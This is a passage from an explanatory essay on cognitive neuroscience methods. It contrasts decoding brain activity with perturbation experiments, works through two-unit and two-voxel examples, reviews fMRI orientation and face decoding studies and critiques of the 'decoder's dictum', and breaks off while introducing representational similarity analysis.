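# Decoding and perturbation in cognitive neuroscience: how to tell information the brain carries from information it uses

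## What it means for the brain to carry information and to use it

Cognitive neuroscience studies how activity in the nervous system gives rise to perception, memory, decisions and movement. Researchers link this activity to mental processes in two broad ways. In decoding, they record the activity and test what they can predict from it. For instance, a computer program can often use responses in a person's visual cortex to tell which of two pictures the person is looking at. In perturbation, researchers change the activity by silencing neurons, damaging tissue or injecting current, and see whether behaviour changes with it.

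Decoding and perturbation can give conflicting results. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) discusses two areas of the macaque brain that carry signals about the direction in which the animal is moving. Activity in the ventral intraparietal area predicts the monkey's judgements of its heading substantially better than activity in the dorsal medial superior temporal area does. Yet temporarily silencing the ventral intraparietal area leaves the judgements unimpaired, while silencing the other area makes them worse. The good predictions show that the ventral intraparietal area carries information about the judgement, but not that the monkey's brain uses it, and much of the field's methodology exists to distinguish those two claims. The same problem has arisen with artificial neural networks, where researchers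 can mistake information the network carries for information it uses, even though they can record and alter everything in it.

### What the instruments measure

Neurons signal to one another mainly with action potentials, brief electrical pulses that a cell fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. A fine electrode close to the cell records each pulse as a spike, a voltage change of tens to hundreds of microvolts lasting less than two milliseconds, according to *Revealing neuronal function through microelectrode array recordings*. Recording spikes usually requires opening the skull, so most such data come from animals. The same electrode also picks up the local field potential, slower voltage changes to which many cells contribute. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) traces extracellular signals mainly to currents at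 synapses, the junctions where one neuron receives input from another.

Studies of people mostly measure brain activity without opening the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the voltages that the brain's electrical currents produce on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the tiny magnetic fields that the same currents produce. Both track activity millisecond by millisecond but locate it imprecisely. According to *The brain timewise*, tens of thousands of nearby neurons must be active in synchrony to produce a measurable MEG signal. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely but tracks it more slowly. It measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, and *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* notes that this signal follows neural activity with a delay of a few seconds. Each voxel combines the activity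 of many neurons, about 40,000 for a typical voxel in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016).

Researchers usually record many responses at once, one for each neuron, electrode or voxel. An activity pattern is the set of these responses at one time, treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each response.

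A neuron further along the pathway receives spikes at its own synapses from the cells that connect to it. It does not receive the value of a voxel or, as de-Wit and colleagues emphasize, the average over many trials that an EEG researcher computes to get rid of noise.

### Present, readable, used

The statement that a brain area "represents" faces, or motion, can mean at least three things.

A brain area carries information about faces if knowing its activity makes an observer less uncertain about whether a face is in view. In information theory, the entropy H(s) of a stimulus s measures the observer's initial uncertainty about it, and the mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing the neural response r reduces that uncertainty. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) define the *sensitivity* of a response as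 the ratio I(s;r)/H(s). It runs from 0, where the response provides no information about the stimulus, to 1, where an observer can infer the stimulus from the response without error.

Saying that a visual area carries information about the visible world is a weak claim, because almost every part of the visual system does. Each stage of processing can preserve or lose information about the object in view but cannot add to it, so the retina carries at least as much of this information as the later areas that depend on it. Glaser, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) remark in *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* that a powerful enough decoder might well classify images from recordings of the retina, but that nobody would conclude from this that the retina's function is to classify images.

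The later areas put the information in a better format, so a stronger claim is that it is readable, meaning that later neurons could extract it with the operations available to them. Researchers usually model those operations as a linear readout, a weighted sum of the incoming activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe how the field came to call information "explicit" when a linear readout can recover it, because it reasoned that a single receiving neuron could do the same in one step.

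Information can be present in neural responses without being readable in this sense. Suppose two neurons each either fire or stay silent. Stimuli of category A make both fire or neither, while stimuli of category B make exactly one fire. An observer who records both neurons can always identify the category. But a neuron that only compares a weighted sum of the two responses with a threshold cannot separate A from B, although a network with an intermediate layer can. Whether information is readable therefore depends on what the receiving neuron or network can compute and which cells it is connected to.

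The strongest claim is that the brain uses the information, meaning that the activity affects later processing and behaviour because of what it is about. Pohl and colleagues call this *functionality*, and say the consequence for method is that "use implies causality." In their toy example, a person decides whether to eat an apple. One brain area tracks the apple's ripeness and drives the decision. Some of its activity spills over into a neighbouring area that has no part in judging ripeness. A decoder trained on the neighbouring area would predict well both whether the apple is ripe and whether the person eats it, although the decision does not depend on activity there.

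The brain can use information only if the information is present and in a format that some later stage can read. Information can meet both conditions without being used. Successful decoding also does not establish that the brain represents the information, and Ritchie and colleagues reject this popular inference, which they call the "decoder's dictum".

### Who receives the signal

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948) provides terms for distinguishing information the brain carries from information it uses. In it, a transmitter turns a message into a signal, a channel carries the signal and adds noise, and a receiver turns the signal back into a message. De-Wit and colleagues argue that neuroscience adopted Shannon's concept of a channel but neglected the receiver.

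They illustrate the point with a thermostat. The temperature gauge is the transmitter, a wire is the channel and the heater is the receiver. In the simplest design, the heater runs only while current flows. But it might instead switch between on and off with each pulse of current, so that the effect of a pulse depends on whether the heater is already on. Or it might respond only to the precise timing of pulses, so that a steady current does nothing. An engineer who clips a meter to the wire could find that the current varies with the temperature of the room, but would still have to examine the heater to learn which feature of the current, if any, controls it.

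Most decoding studies, on this view, treat the *experimenter as receiver*. They measure what a scientist with a recording and a trained classifier can recover, which de-Wit and colleagues call potential information. Studying how the brain uses information means treating the *cortex as receiver* and asking what the areas that get input from the recorded area can recover, and what they in fact respond to. In V1, for example, single cells fire when an edge of a certain orientation appears, but one cell's firing rate may not inform the next area, V2, of an edge. V2 might respond only when a particular group of V1 cells fires together, or it might depend on the timing of the first spikes. An fMRI decoder also often combines voxels from the whole of V1, whereas a V2 neuron gets its input from a small region. A linear readout that works well for the experimenter may therefore have no counterpart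 among the cells that V1 projects to.

Their most telling example is the retinotopic map. Neighbouring points on the retina drive neighbouring points in V1, so an observer can see where an object is from a picture of activity in the cortex. But other neurons have no obvious way to detect that two V1 cells lie side by side. The layout may shorten the wiring, but downstream neurons need not have access to the layout itself.

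De-Wit and colleagues go further and say that a signal without a receiver is not information. The mathematical definition of mutual information doesn't require a receiver, since it depends only on the joint probabilities of two variables. Pohl and colleagues keep the ordinary sense of information and treat its use as a separate matter. The disagreement looks largely verbal, and distinguishing two terms resolves it. *Decodable information* is what an outside observer can extract with a given decoder, and *used information* is what affects later processing and behaviour because of what it is about. De-Wit and colleagues also concede that the scheme fits the cortex imperfectly, because areas send signals back to the areas that drive them, so the same tissue is both transmitter and receiver. Sometimes the experimenter is also the intended receiver, as when doctors scan an unresponsive patient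 for signs of consciousness.

### Observing and intervening

If use is causal, a recording experiment alone cannot establish it. When the researcher chooses the stimulus at random, the experiment supports a causal conclusion about the stimulus's effect on the neurons, but not about the neurons' effect on behaviour, because the brain still determines the neural activity.

The timing of a signal cannot by itself show that the brain uses it to produce behaviour. Glaser and colleagues point out that signals about a coming movement can appear in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body position, before the movement begins. The motor cortex may have sent it a copy of the command. Pohl and colleagues argue that observation alone cannot rule out an unrecorded source that drives both the activity and the behaviour. Better statistics still narrow down which signals the brain might use.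 In *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) criticise researchers for mostly studying how responses encode stimuli separately from how they inform choices. They propose looking for features of activity that do both, then testing those features by intervention.

An intervention sets neural activity independently of its usual causes. If behaviour then changes while the stimulus and the task stay the same, the activity had some causal role. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, classifies interventions by what they test. Silencing an area tests whether it is *necessary*, that is, whether the animal can do the task without it. Stimulating an area tests whether activity there is *sufficient* to produce or shift the behaviour. In one experiment it describes, monkeys sorted sounds into categories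 while researchers passed current into the auditory cortex. At sites in one area, the current biased the monkeys towards the category that matched the site's frequency tuning. Stimulating a neighbouring area had no such systematic effect.

Whether a brain area is necessary or sufficient depends on the conditions of the experiment. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* stresses that a finding that an area is unnecessary holds for one task under one set of conditions. It gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that memory retrieval does not need this area, yet activity there can be sufficient to bring a memory back. Sufficiency also depends on conditions, since applying current to one area moves an animal's arm only if the rest of the brain and the arm are working.

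Changing a system's output by disrupting or stimulating part of it does not show what information the system uses. Cutting the mains supply to the thermostat's heater makes the room go cold, so the supply is necessary for heating, but it carries no information about temperature. Connecting a battery straight to the heater warms the room, which shows that the heater responds to current, but not whether the gauge ever sends any. Similarly, de-Wit and colleagues observe that a lesion or a standard pulse of magnetic stimulation disrupts firing rates, spike timing and population patterns together, so even a clear effect on behaviour does not reveal which of them carried the information.

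### A worked example with two units

The three claims come apart even in a system small enough to calculate by hand. On each trial a stimulus s takes the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two units respond to it:

r₁ = s + n₁

r₂ = s + n₂

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so noise tends to shift both units' responses in the same direction, as it does in neurons with common inputs. A subject reports the stimulus as +1 or −1. Silencing a unit fixes its response at 0, and a subject guesses if every response used for the report is 0.

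An observer who guesses s from the sign of r₁ is right 84.1 per cent of the time, which is the probability that Gaussian noise does not exceed one standard deviation in the wrong direction. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the sign of r₁ has a sensitivity of 0.37. Both figures are the same for r₂, and nothing in the relation between stimulus and response distinguishes the two units.

Now let the subject's choice be the sign of r₂ alone, so that r₁ has no effect on it. The subject is correct on 84.1 per cent of trials. Yet the sign of r₁ agrees with the choice on 87.8 per cent of trials, more often than it agrees with the stimulus. The sign of r₁ is also wrong on 62 per cent of the trials where the subject errs, compared with 16 per cent of all trials. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues describe how a real neuron that the brain does not read can still predict choices if its noise correlates with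 that of a neuron the brain does read.

Intervention distinguishes information the brain carries from information it uses. The subject chooses +1 with probability 87.8 per cent when we observe that r₁ is positive, but with probability 50 per cent when we force r₁ to be positive, because the forced value gives no information about s and does not affect r₂. Causal modellers call this forcing the "do operation", a term that *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation* applies to experiments on brains. Silencing r₁ also has no effect on the subject's performance, whereas silencing r₂ reduces it to chance.

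So far silencing gives the right answer. Now suppose the choice is the sign of r₁ + r₂, so the subject uses both units equally. Adding the responses doubles the signal, but it also nearly doubles the noise, from 1 to 1.90, because the units share most of their noise. Accuracy therefore rises only to 85.4 per cent. If either unit is silenced, the subject can still use the other, and accuracy falls only to 84.1 per cent.

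| | Choice = sign of r₂ | Choice = sign of r₁ + r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus decoded from r₁ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Choice predicted from r₁ | 87.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct choices, both units intact | 84.1% | 85.4% |
| Correct choices, r₁ silenced | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Correct choices, r₂ silenced | 50% | 84.1% |

Losing a unit that supplies half the evidence lowers the subject's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. By a standard power calculation, an experimenter would need about 12,500 trials with the unit intact and as many with it silenced to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5 per cent level. Few animals will complete that many trials, so a typical study would report no effect. The drop is this small because the two units' noise is correlated. With independent noise, the pair would reach 92.1 per cent, and silencing one unit would lower accuracy by eight points. The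 example also assumes a fixed readout, whereas a real brain may shift its weights towards the surviving cells (compensation), which can make the loss even harder to detect.

In this example, stimulation reveals use better than silencing does. Suppose the experimenter raises r₁ by 2, the difference the stimulus itself makes to it, on trials where s is −1. If the choice depends on r₂ alone, the subject still reports +1 on 15.9 per cent of these trials. If it depends on the sum of r₁ and r₂, such reports rise from 14.6 to 50 per cent, so a few dozen trials would reveal a use of r₁ that is hard to detect by silencing. But stimulation has to shift activity in a direction that the readout weighs. If the experimenter raises r₁ by 2 and lowers r₂ by 2, the sum doesn't change and neither does any choice, even though the choice depends on both units.

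## Decoding: what a trained classifier reveals about brain activity

In the two-unit example, the observer already knew that a positive response pointed to +1. Researchers recording from a real brain don't know which neurons or voxels respond more to which stimulus. So they train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to weight the responses, and then test whether it labels new activity patterns correctly.

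### How a decoding analysis works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fMRI patterns in V1 differ between a grating (a set of parallel stripes) that tilts left and one that tilts right. To get one activity pattern per trial, the researcher shifts the data by about four seconds to allow for the slow blood response, then averages each voxel's signal over the trial. The researcher then chooses voxels, either by anatomy or from a separate scan that shows which ones respond to the part of the visual field where the gratings appear. Adding more voxels can lower accuracy, because uninformative ones add noise (Tong and Pratte, 2012, *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*).

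A linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of the N responses:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N + b

Here xᵢ is the response of voxel i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. The classifier outputs "left" if g(x) is above zero and "right" otherwise. In the space of activity patterns, the points where g(x) = 0 form a boundary between the two outputs, which is a line for two voxels and a plane for three. Training finds weights that put the left-tilt patterns on one side of the boundary and the right-tilt patterns on the other.

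Two voxels are enough to show what the weights add. Measure each voxel relative to its own average, and suppose that a left tilt shifts voxel 1 up by half a unit and voxel 2 down by half a unit, while a right tilt does the reverse. Each voxel has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.8. From either voxel alone, the researcher would guess the tilt correctly 69.1 per cent of the time. Averaging the two, as older fMRI analyses did across a whole region, leaves nothing to go on because the shifts cancel. But with weights of 1 and −1, the shifts add up while most of the shared noise cancels, and accuracy rises to 94.3 per cent. (The best weights thus depend on the noise as well as the signal, so a large weight does not mark a voxel as informative.)

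Accuracy on the training trials means little, because with 400 voxels and 40 trials, some set of weights will separate the two kinds of trial perfectly even if every response is a random number. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, in which they set aside part of the data, train the classifier on the rest, test it on the part they set aside, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. In fMRI they usually set aside a whole run, an unbroken period of scanning, because trials within a run are not independent.

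The researcher finally compares the average accuracy with chance, which is 50 per cent for two equally frequent conditions. A common method is to rerun the analysis many times, shuffling the labels each time, and count how often the accuracy is at least as high as with the real labels. A statistically significant accuracy can still be very close to chance. Independent guesses would give 60 or more correct answers out of 100 about 3 per cent of the time, and 530 or more out of 1,000 about as often.

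### Faces, shoes and stripes

*Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) popularised the approach with an even simpler method than a trained classifier. Haxby and colleagues scanned six people while they looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, bottles, shoes, scissors and scrambled pictures. The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, contains a region that responds more to faces than to other objects, and many researchers regarded it as a specialised face module. Haxby and colleagues split each person's data into odd and even runs, then compared the patterns across the two halves. They counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the shoe pattern in one half correlated better with the shoe pattern in the other half than with the bottle pattern. They got 96 per cent of these pairwise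 comparisons right, and made no errors for faces, houses or scrambled pictures.

Haxby and colleagues then left out the voxels that responded most strongly to a category, and could still identify it. Even within a region that responded most to one category, the patterns of activity distinguished all the other categories. They concluded that the brain represents faces and objects in a widely distributed and overlapping way.

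The experiment shows that information about faces extends beyond the face region, but it leaves open whether the brain relies on the weaker responses elsewhere to recognise a face. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a neural network model on photographs from an earlier fMRI experiment and ran pattern analyses on its object-encoding layer. The results agreed both with those of Haxby and colleagues and with those of a 2002 study that seemed to contradict them. If one system can produce both sets of results, researchers cannot use either set alone to decide between the theories they built on them.

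Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, tried to decode the orientation of a grating, which most researchers thought was too fine a detail for fMRI. Cells in V1 that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide. The voxels were 3 mm on each side, so one would expect each to contain cells of every preference and to respond equally to all orientations.

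Four people watched gratings in eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart. Each trial lasted 16 seconds, and the stripes changed position at random with every flash so that no patch of the screen was consistently bright for one orientation. Each person saw each orientation 20 to 24 times. The decoder computed one weighted sum for each orientation and chose the orientation with the largest sum. With 400 voxels from V1 and its neighbour V2, the root mean squared error was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees for the four people, against 52.8 degrees for random guessing. For two of the people, Kamitani and Tong trained the decoder on scans from one day and tested it on scans from another, 31 and 40 days apart, and the errors hardly grew.

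Different orientations might have provoked slightly different eye movements, and the decoder might have picked up their effects. Eye movements would have affected both hemispheres, so Kamitani and Tong checked by showing an independent grating on each side of the screen. Activity in each hemisphere predicted the orientation on the opposite side, from which that hemisphere receives visual input, with 96.1 per cent accuracy, but the orientation on its own side with only 54.9 per cent.

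The researchers also tested whether the decoder could identify which of two patterns a person was attending to. After training it on single gratings at 45 and 135 degrees, they showed people the two overlaid and told them which one to watch for small changes in stripe width. The decoder identified the attended grating on almost 80 per cent of trials, although the picture was the same whichever grating people attended to.

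### What the orientation decoder reads

Researchers agree that V1 responds to orientation, but they disagree about which feature of the fMRI signal lets a classifier detect that response.

Kamitani and Tong's own explanation relies on slight irregularities in the orientation columns. One voxel may contain a few more cells that prefer vertical lines, the next a few more that prefer horizontal ones, and a classifier can combine hundreds of these small biases. They tested the idea by simulating a row of 100,000 columns, sampled by 100 voxels that shifted a little from trial to trial, as they would if the head moved. Decoding was poor when the preferred orientation rotated evenly along the row, but resembled the real results when they added some random variation.

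But V1 also has an orientation bias on a much coarser scale. Parts of it respond somewhat more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A vertical grating would then produce a slightly stronger response in the cortex that maps the areas directly above and below the centre, and a horizontal grating in the cortex that maps the areas to either side. A classifier could read the orientation from this broad pattern without using the columns. Kamitani and Tong had already tested this possibility by dividing the voxels into 16 sectors by direction from the centre of gaze and equalising the average response of every sector on every trial. The mean error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees. In 2011, Freeman and colleagues still argued that orientation decoding depends on such coarse maps and not on columns.

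The decoded orientation could also come from the edge of the stimulus. The stripes produce a pattern of contrast there that changes with their orientation, and a classifier could pick up the response to it in the corresponding strip of V1. To avoid this, Kamitani and Tong selected voxels that respond to a slightly smaller area than the gratings covered. Wardle and colleagues concluded in 2017 that activity from edges is not necessary to explain the decoding.

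Later experiments make it unlikely that coarse maps are the only source of the orientation information decoded from V1. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (Alink, Krugliak and colleagues, 2013) found that orientation can be decoded without globally coherent stimuli or V1-wide patterns of preference. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) used 2 mm voxels and found voxels with reliably opposite preferences intermingled within a small patch of V1. Either set of voxels alone was enough to decode orientation. A smooth map across V1 cannot produce this pattern. Tong and Pratte also cite high-resolution scans of cats and people in which orientation information appears at scales from less than a millimetre to several millimetres. Several sources probably contribute, and it is hard to know how much each contributes in a given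 experiment.

V1 is one of the best-understood areas of the cortex, and researchers could safely conclude that it carries orientation information before anyone scanned a person's brain. They have no such independent knowledge of less familiar areas.

### Misleading successes

A property can be decoded more accurately from one brain area than from another that specialises in it. The middle temporal area (MT) specialises in motion. Most of its cells respond selectively to direction, while fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet in a 2009 experiment with moving coloured dots, which Ritchie and colleagues discuss, Seymour and colleagues classified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1 and 65 per cent from MT. A later study found a direction-dependent bias in the fMRI response of V1 and the areas next to it, but not of MT, which probably explains the difference.

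Decoding accuracy sets only a lower bound on the information in a signal. For two equally likely conditions, an accuracy of p means that the signal contains at least 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the condition. That is at least 0.42 bits for an accuracy of 86 per cent and at least 0.07 bits for 65 per cent. The neurons in MT may well carry more information about motion than those in V1, but in a spatial arrangement that is lost when each voxel averages over many neurons.

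A classifier can also succeed because of something the experimenter did not intend to study. Suppose 20 people apply two rules, A and B, and half are slower with A while the other half are slower with B. Suppose also that activity in a frontal region rises with time spent on the task, so that each person's slower rule raises it by one standard deviation of the trial-to-trial noise. A conventional group analysis subtracts activity under B from activity under A and averages over people, so the opposite effects cancel. Decoding trains a separate classifier for each person, so it can use a difference in either direction and be right 69 per cent of the time for everyone. The researcher might conclude that the region represents the rules, when its activity reflects only how long people took.

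Todd and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2013. According to Discover magazine's *fMRI: More Voxels, More Problems?*, they argued that pattern analysis only identifies places where activity differs between conditions in most people's brains. Counterbalancing across people, the usual safeguard in psychology, doesn't prevent the problem, because averaging accuracies discards the direction of each person's effect. A better safeguard is to estimate how each voxel's response varies with reaction time and subtract that variation before training the classifier.

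Successful decoding also doesn't prove that the information lies in a pattern. Ritchie and colleagues cite a simulation by Davis and colleagues in which the only signal was a single, region-wide effect. A classifier decoded it reliably even though conventional tests missed it.

### Information that fMRI misses

A failure to decode is also hard to interpret, because neurons can carry information that a classifier cannot extract from fMRI scans. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) showed macaques pictures of five men, each from five viewpoints. They applied pattern analysis to fMRI scans and single-neuron recordings from the face patches, small regions of the monkey's visual system dedicated to faces. Viewpoint could be decoded well from every patch with either method. The man's identity was very strongly present in the neurons of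 the anterior patches but could not be decoded from the scans.

They attribute the failure to how the neurons are arranged. Cells with similar preferences for viewpoint cluster together, but cells with similar preferences for identity cluster only weakly. If a voxel contains 40,000 neurons and each prefers one of two faces at random, the two groups will typically differ by roughly 200 cells, or 0.5 per cent of the total. If the same cells come in clusters of 1,000 that share a preference, the typical difference is about 16 per cent. The neurons carry equally good information in both cases, but the voxel reveals much of it only when they are clustered.

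Neurons in an anterior patch called AL encode both viewpoint and identity, but Dubois and colleagues could decode only viewpoint from fMRI data. This undermines an argument researchers often use to defend a negative result, that the data cannot simply be too noisy if something else decodes from the same area.

The same problem arises on a larger scale in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible behaviour. A 2018 meta-analysis of published fMRI studies put typical decoding accuracy there at 55.4 per cent, close to chance, compared with 66.6 per cent in occipital and 71.0 per cent in temporal visual areas. The prefrontal cortex might carry less of the information researchers look for, or its neurons might be arranged in a way that fMRI cannot resolve, and researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from accuracy alone.

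Disputes about consciousness now depend partly on decoding results. Block writes in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* that researchers treat failures to decode what a person perceives from the prefrontal cortex as evidence against theories that tie consciousness to cognition. But with electrodes inside the skull, researchers can decode high-level features of what people see, though not low-level ones, from the prefrontal cortex. This decoding succeeds only briefly, even when the perception continues. Block notes that people have cited these results both for and against the theories.

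### The case against the decoder's dictum

The decoder's dictum is the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of representation. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind it and look for the step that fails.

Ritchie and colleagues accept the first step in the argument for the dictum, that if a classifier can distinguish two conditions from brain activity, the activity contains information about them. They also accept that if the brain stores information in the joint activity of many neurons and later uses it, some procedure must be able to recover it. These claims do not yet support the dictum, because the information the classifier recovers might not be the information the brain stores. Defenders of the dictum therefore add that a pattern represents whatever reliably causes it, provided that the information is in a format later stages of processing can use.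 Philosophers have objected that representing something takes more than carrying information about it, but Ritchie and colleagues are willing to set that objection aside.

They deny the remaining premise, that a linear classifier resembles the brain's own readout closely enough to stand in for it. The premise has some appeal because a neuron can compute something like a weighted sum. It also explains why decoding researchers distrust more flexible classifiers. Kamitani and Tong showed that their linear detectors could not determine a grating's orientation from the brightness of its pixels, but could once the image had passed through nonlinear filters resembling V1 cells. A classifier that contained such filters could extract orientation from a camera image by doing the filtering itself.

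Everyone in the debate agrees that success with a powerful nonlinear classifier would not show what an area represents. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have a milder form of the same fault, which they call being "informationally greedy". A linear classifier will use any consistent difference between conditions, whether it comes from orientation columns, a coarse map, the edge of the display or time on task. Its training does not favour the differences that downstream neurons respond to. So although neurons could carry out the classifier's computation, they may not carry it out on the signals the classifier uses.

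To show that the dictum is not a straw man, Ritchie and colleagues quote decoding studies and reviews that rely on it, though they exempt research that uses decoding to trace where and when processing happens. The results for motion in V1 and MT rule out restricting the dictum to areas where decoding works best. In their view, it is also not enough for decoded information to predict behaviour, since V1 activity can do so by influencing later stages that put the information into a different format.

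They would accept a closer link to behaviour as better evidence. The distance of a pattern x from a linear classifier's boundary is |g(x)| divided by the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + w_N²). Psychological models of decision-making predict that people respond faster when the evidence lies further from their boundary between two answers. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that people were faster to categorise objects whose brain patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary. This links the arrangement of the patterns, and not just their content, to behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues say that such results are not enough by themselves, and the two-unit example shows why. Because the two units share noise, the unit that the subject ignores tends to respond strongly on the same trials as the one that drives the choice. The distance of its response from the boundary would therefore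 predict reaction times too.

### What linear decoding can test

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, defend a more limited use of decoding. They value linear decoders because success indicates that the information is in a readable format. They do not treat a decoder as a model of what the brain computes, because in vision studies it runs in the wrong direction, from brain activity back to the stimulus, whereas the brain has to turn that activity into behaviour.

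What a decoder's success reveals depends on the test data. A decoder trained to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one of a dog, then tested on new responses to the same two photographs, should succeed anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because different images produce different activity. Using a hundred photographs is no more informative if the same hundred appear in training and testing, since a decoder with many weights can in effect memorise them. An informative test uses cats and dogs that were absent from training. A linear decoder fails this test on retinal responses because the two categories are too entangled there. If it succeeds on responses from another area, that area has put information about the category, or about visual features that go with it, into a more accessible form. To find out which features, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest testing the same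 decoder on artificial images that contain only some of them, such as the shape of the ears.

This answers part of the case against linear classifiers. They may use whatever information helps them classify, but they cannot extract everything. If a test is well chosen, a classifier would be unlikely to succeed in an area that lacked the right format, so its success is informative.

The argument is strongest for recordings of neurons, but it carries over to fMRI to some extent. If a voxel's signal is roughly the sum of its neurons' activity, a weighted sum of voxels is also a weighted sum of neurons, with the same weight for every neuron in a voxel. Information that a linear decoder finds in voxels would then be linearly readable from the neurons as well. But information that is linearly readable from neurons may not be linearly readable from voxels. In the face patches, for example, reading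 identity requires different weights for neighbouring cells, which no combination of voxels provides. Even when a linear decoder works on voxels, de-Wit and colleagues warn that its weighted sum may have no counterpart in the brain. Blood flow also follows neural activity only approximately.

*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) proposes making decoding part of the definition of representation. Under its definition, an activity pattern h represents a signal s if and only if s = π(h), where π is some readout procedure, regardless of what caused the pattern. This handles cases that are awkward for a purely causal account. If someone sees a rope and reports a snake, the activity in their visual cortex represents a snake. If a decoder trained on waking activity outputs "dog" during a dream, the sleeping brain's activity represents a dog.

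On this definition many patterns can represent the same thing, and Onoo and colleagues used artificial networks to measure how many. They added noise to the internal activity of VGG19, a network trained to classify photographs, and searched for the image that best reproduced the noisy activity. In the lower layers they recovered nearly the original image even when the correlation between the noisy and original activity was only 0.3. Recovery withstood more noise for images that the network classified correctly than for images it got wrong, though this comparison used only eight of each.

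The definition makes the decoder's dictum true, but only relative to the chosen π. If any procedure is allowed, even the retina represents the category of every object in view. If π is the person's own report, the definition comes much closer to capturing information the brain uses. But treating the report as a function of activity in the visual cortex assumes that the report depends on that activity, which is what a perturbation experiment is meant to test. The proposal is best read as a precise account of decodable information that requires researchers to specify the decoder.

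### Inferences that do not need the dictum

Some conclusions from decoding hold whether or not the classifier resembles the brain's readout. In Kamitani and Tong's attention experiment, for example, people saw the same two overlapping gratings whichever one they attended to, and the control experiment made eye movements an unlikely explanation. The difference in V1 and V2 must therefore have come from inside the brain, so attention must affect activity at these early stages of visual processing, whether the decoder relied on a fine- or coarse-scale signal.

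Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar case. Williams and colleagues (2008) showed people objects away from the centre of gaze and decoded the objects' shape from the part of V1 that maps the centre, where nothing had appeared. That part of V1 received no direct signal about the objects from the eyes, so they inferred that later visual areas had sent information back to it. The inference does not require V1 to represent object shape, and it would hold even if the information played no part in recognising the objects. To test whether it does, researchers would have to disrupt that part of V1 while people try to recognise objects away from the centre of gaze.

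## Representational similarity analysis: comparing the geometry of activity patterns

A decoder usually tests one distinction at a time, such as left tilt against right tilt. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) covers all the distinctions among a set of stimuli at once. The researcher measures the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli and enters the distances in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

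Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced the method in 2008, partly to compare activity patterns across humans, monkeys and artificial networks. Researchers cannot compare these patterns directly, because no voxel in a person's brain corresponds to a particular neuron in a monkey's brain or a particular unit in a network. But they can show all three the same pictures and compare the RDMs, whose rows and columns represent those pictures in every case.

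### Building the matrix

The distance from cat to dog equals the distance from dog to cat, so an RDM for n stimuli contains n(n − 1)/2 separate values. The researcher has to choose how to measure them. Let x and y be the activity patterns for two stimuli. The correlation distance is

d = 1 − r(x, y)

where r is the correlation across neurons or voxels. It ignores the overall level of activity, so the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are at distance zero. That is useful if the level reflects only how alert the person was, but not if the level itself carries information. The squared Euclidean distance, Σ(xₖ − yₖ)², does register the level, but it treats noisy and reliable voxels alike. The squared Mahalanobis distance corrects for noise:

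D² = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which gives the noise variance of each voxel and how much noise the voxels share. In the earlier two-voxel example, the tilts shifted the voxels in opposite directions, so the patterns differed by (1, −1). If the tilts had shifted both voxels the same way, the difference would have been (1, 1). The squared Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases, but because the voxels share most of their noise, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² is 10 in the first case and only 1.1 in the second. The best linear classifier would be right 94 per cent of the time in the first case and 70 per cent in the second, a difference reflected in the Mahalanobis distance but not in the Euclidean distance.

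Noise also inflates distances. Suppose two stimuli produce identical responses in 100 voxels, and each measured response has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Squaring makes every chance difference positive, so the measured squared Euclidean distance is about 200 instead of 0. If the true responses differ by 0.5 in every voxel, the measured distance is about 225 instead of 25.

Cross-validation removes this bias. The researcher estimates the difference between the patterns twice, from separate runs, and multiplies the two estimates:

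D²cv = (x₁ − y₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x₂ − y₂)

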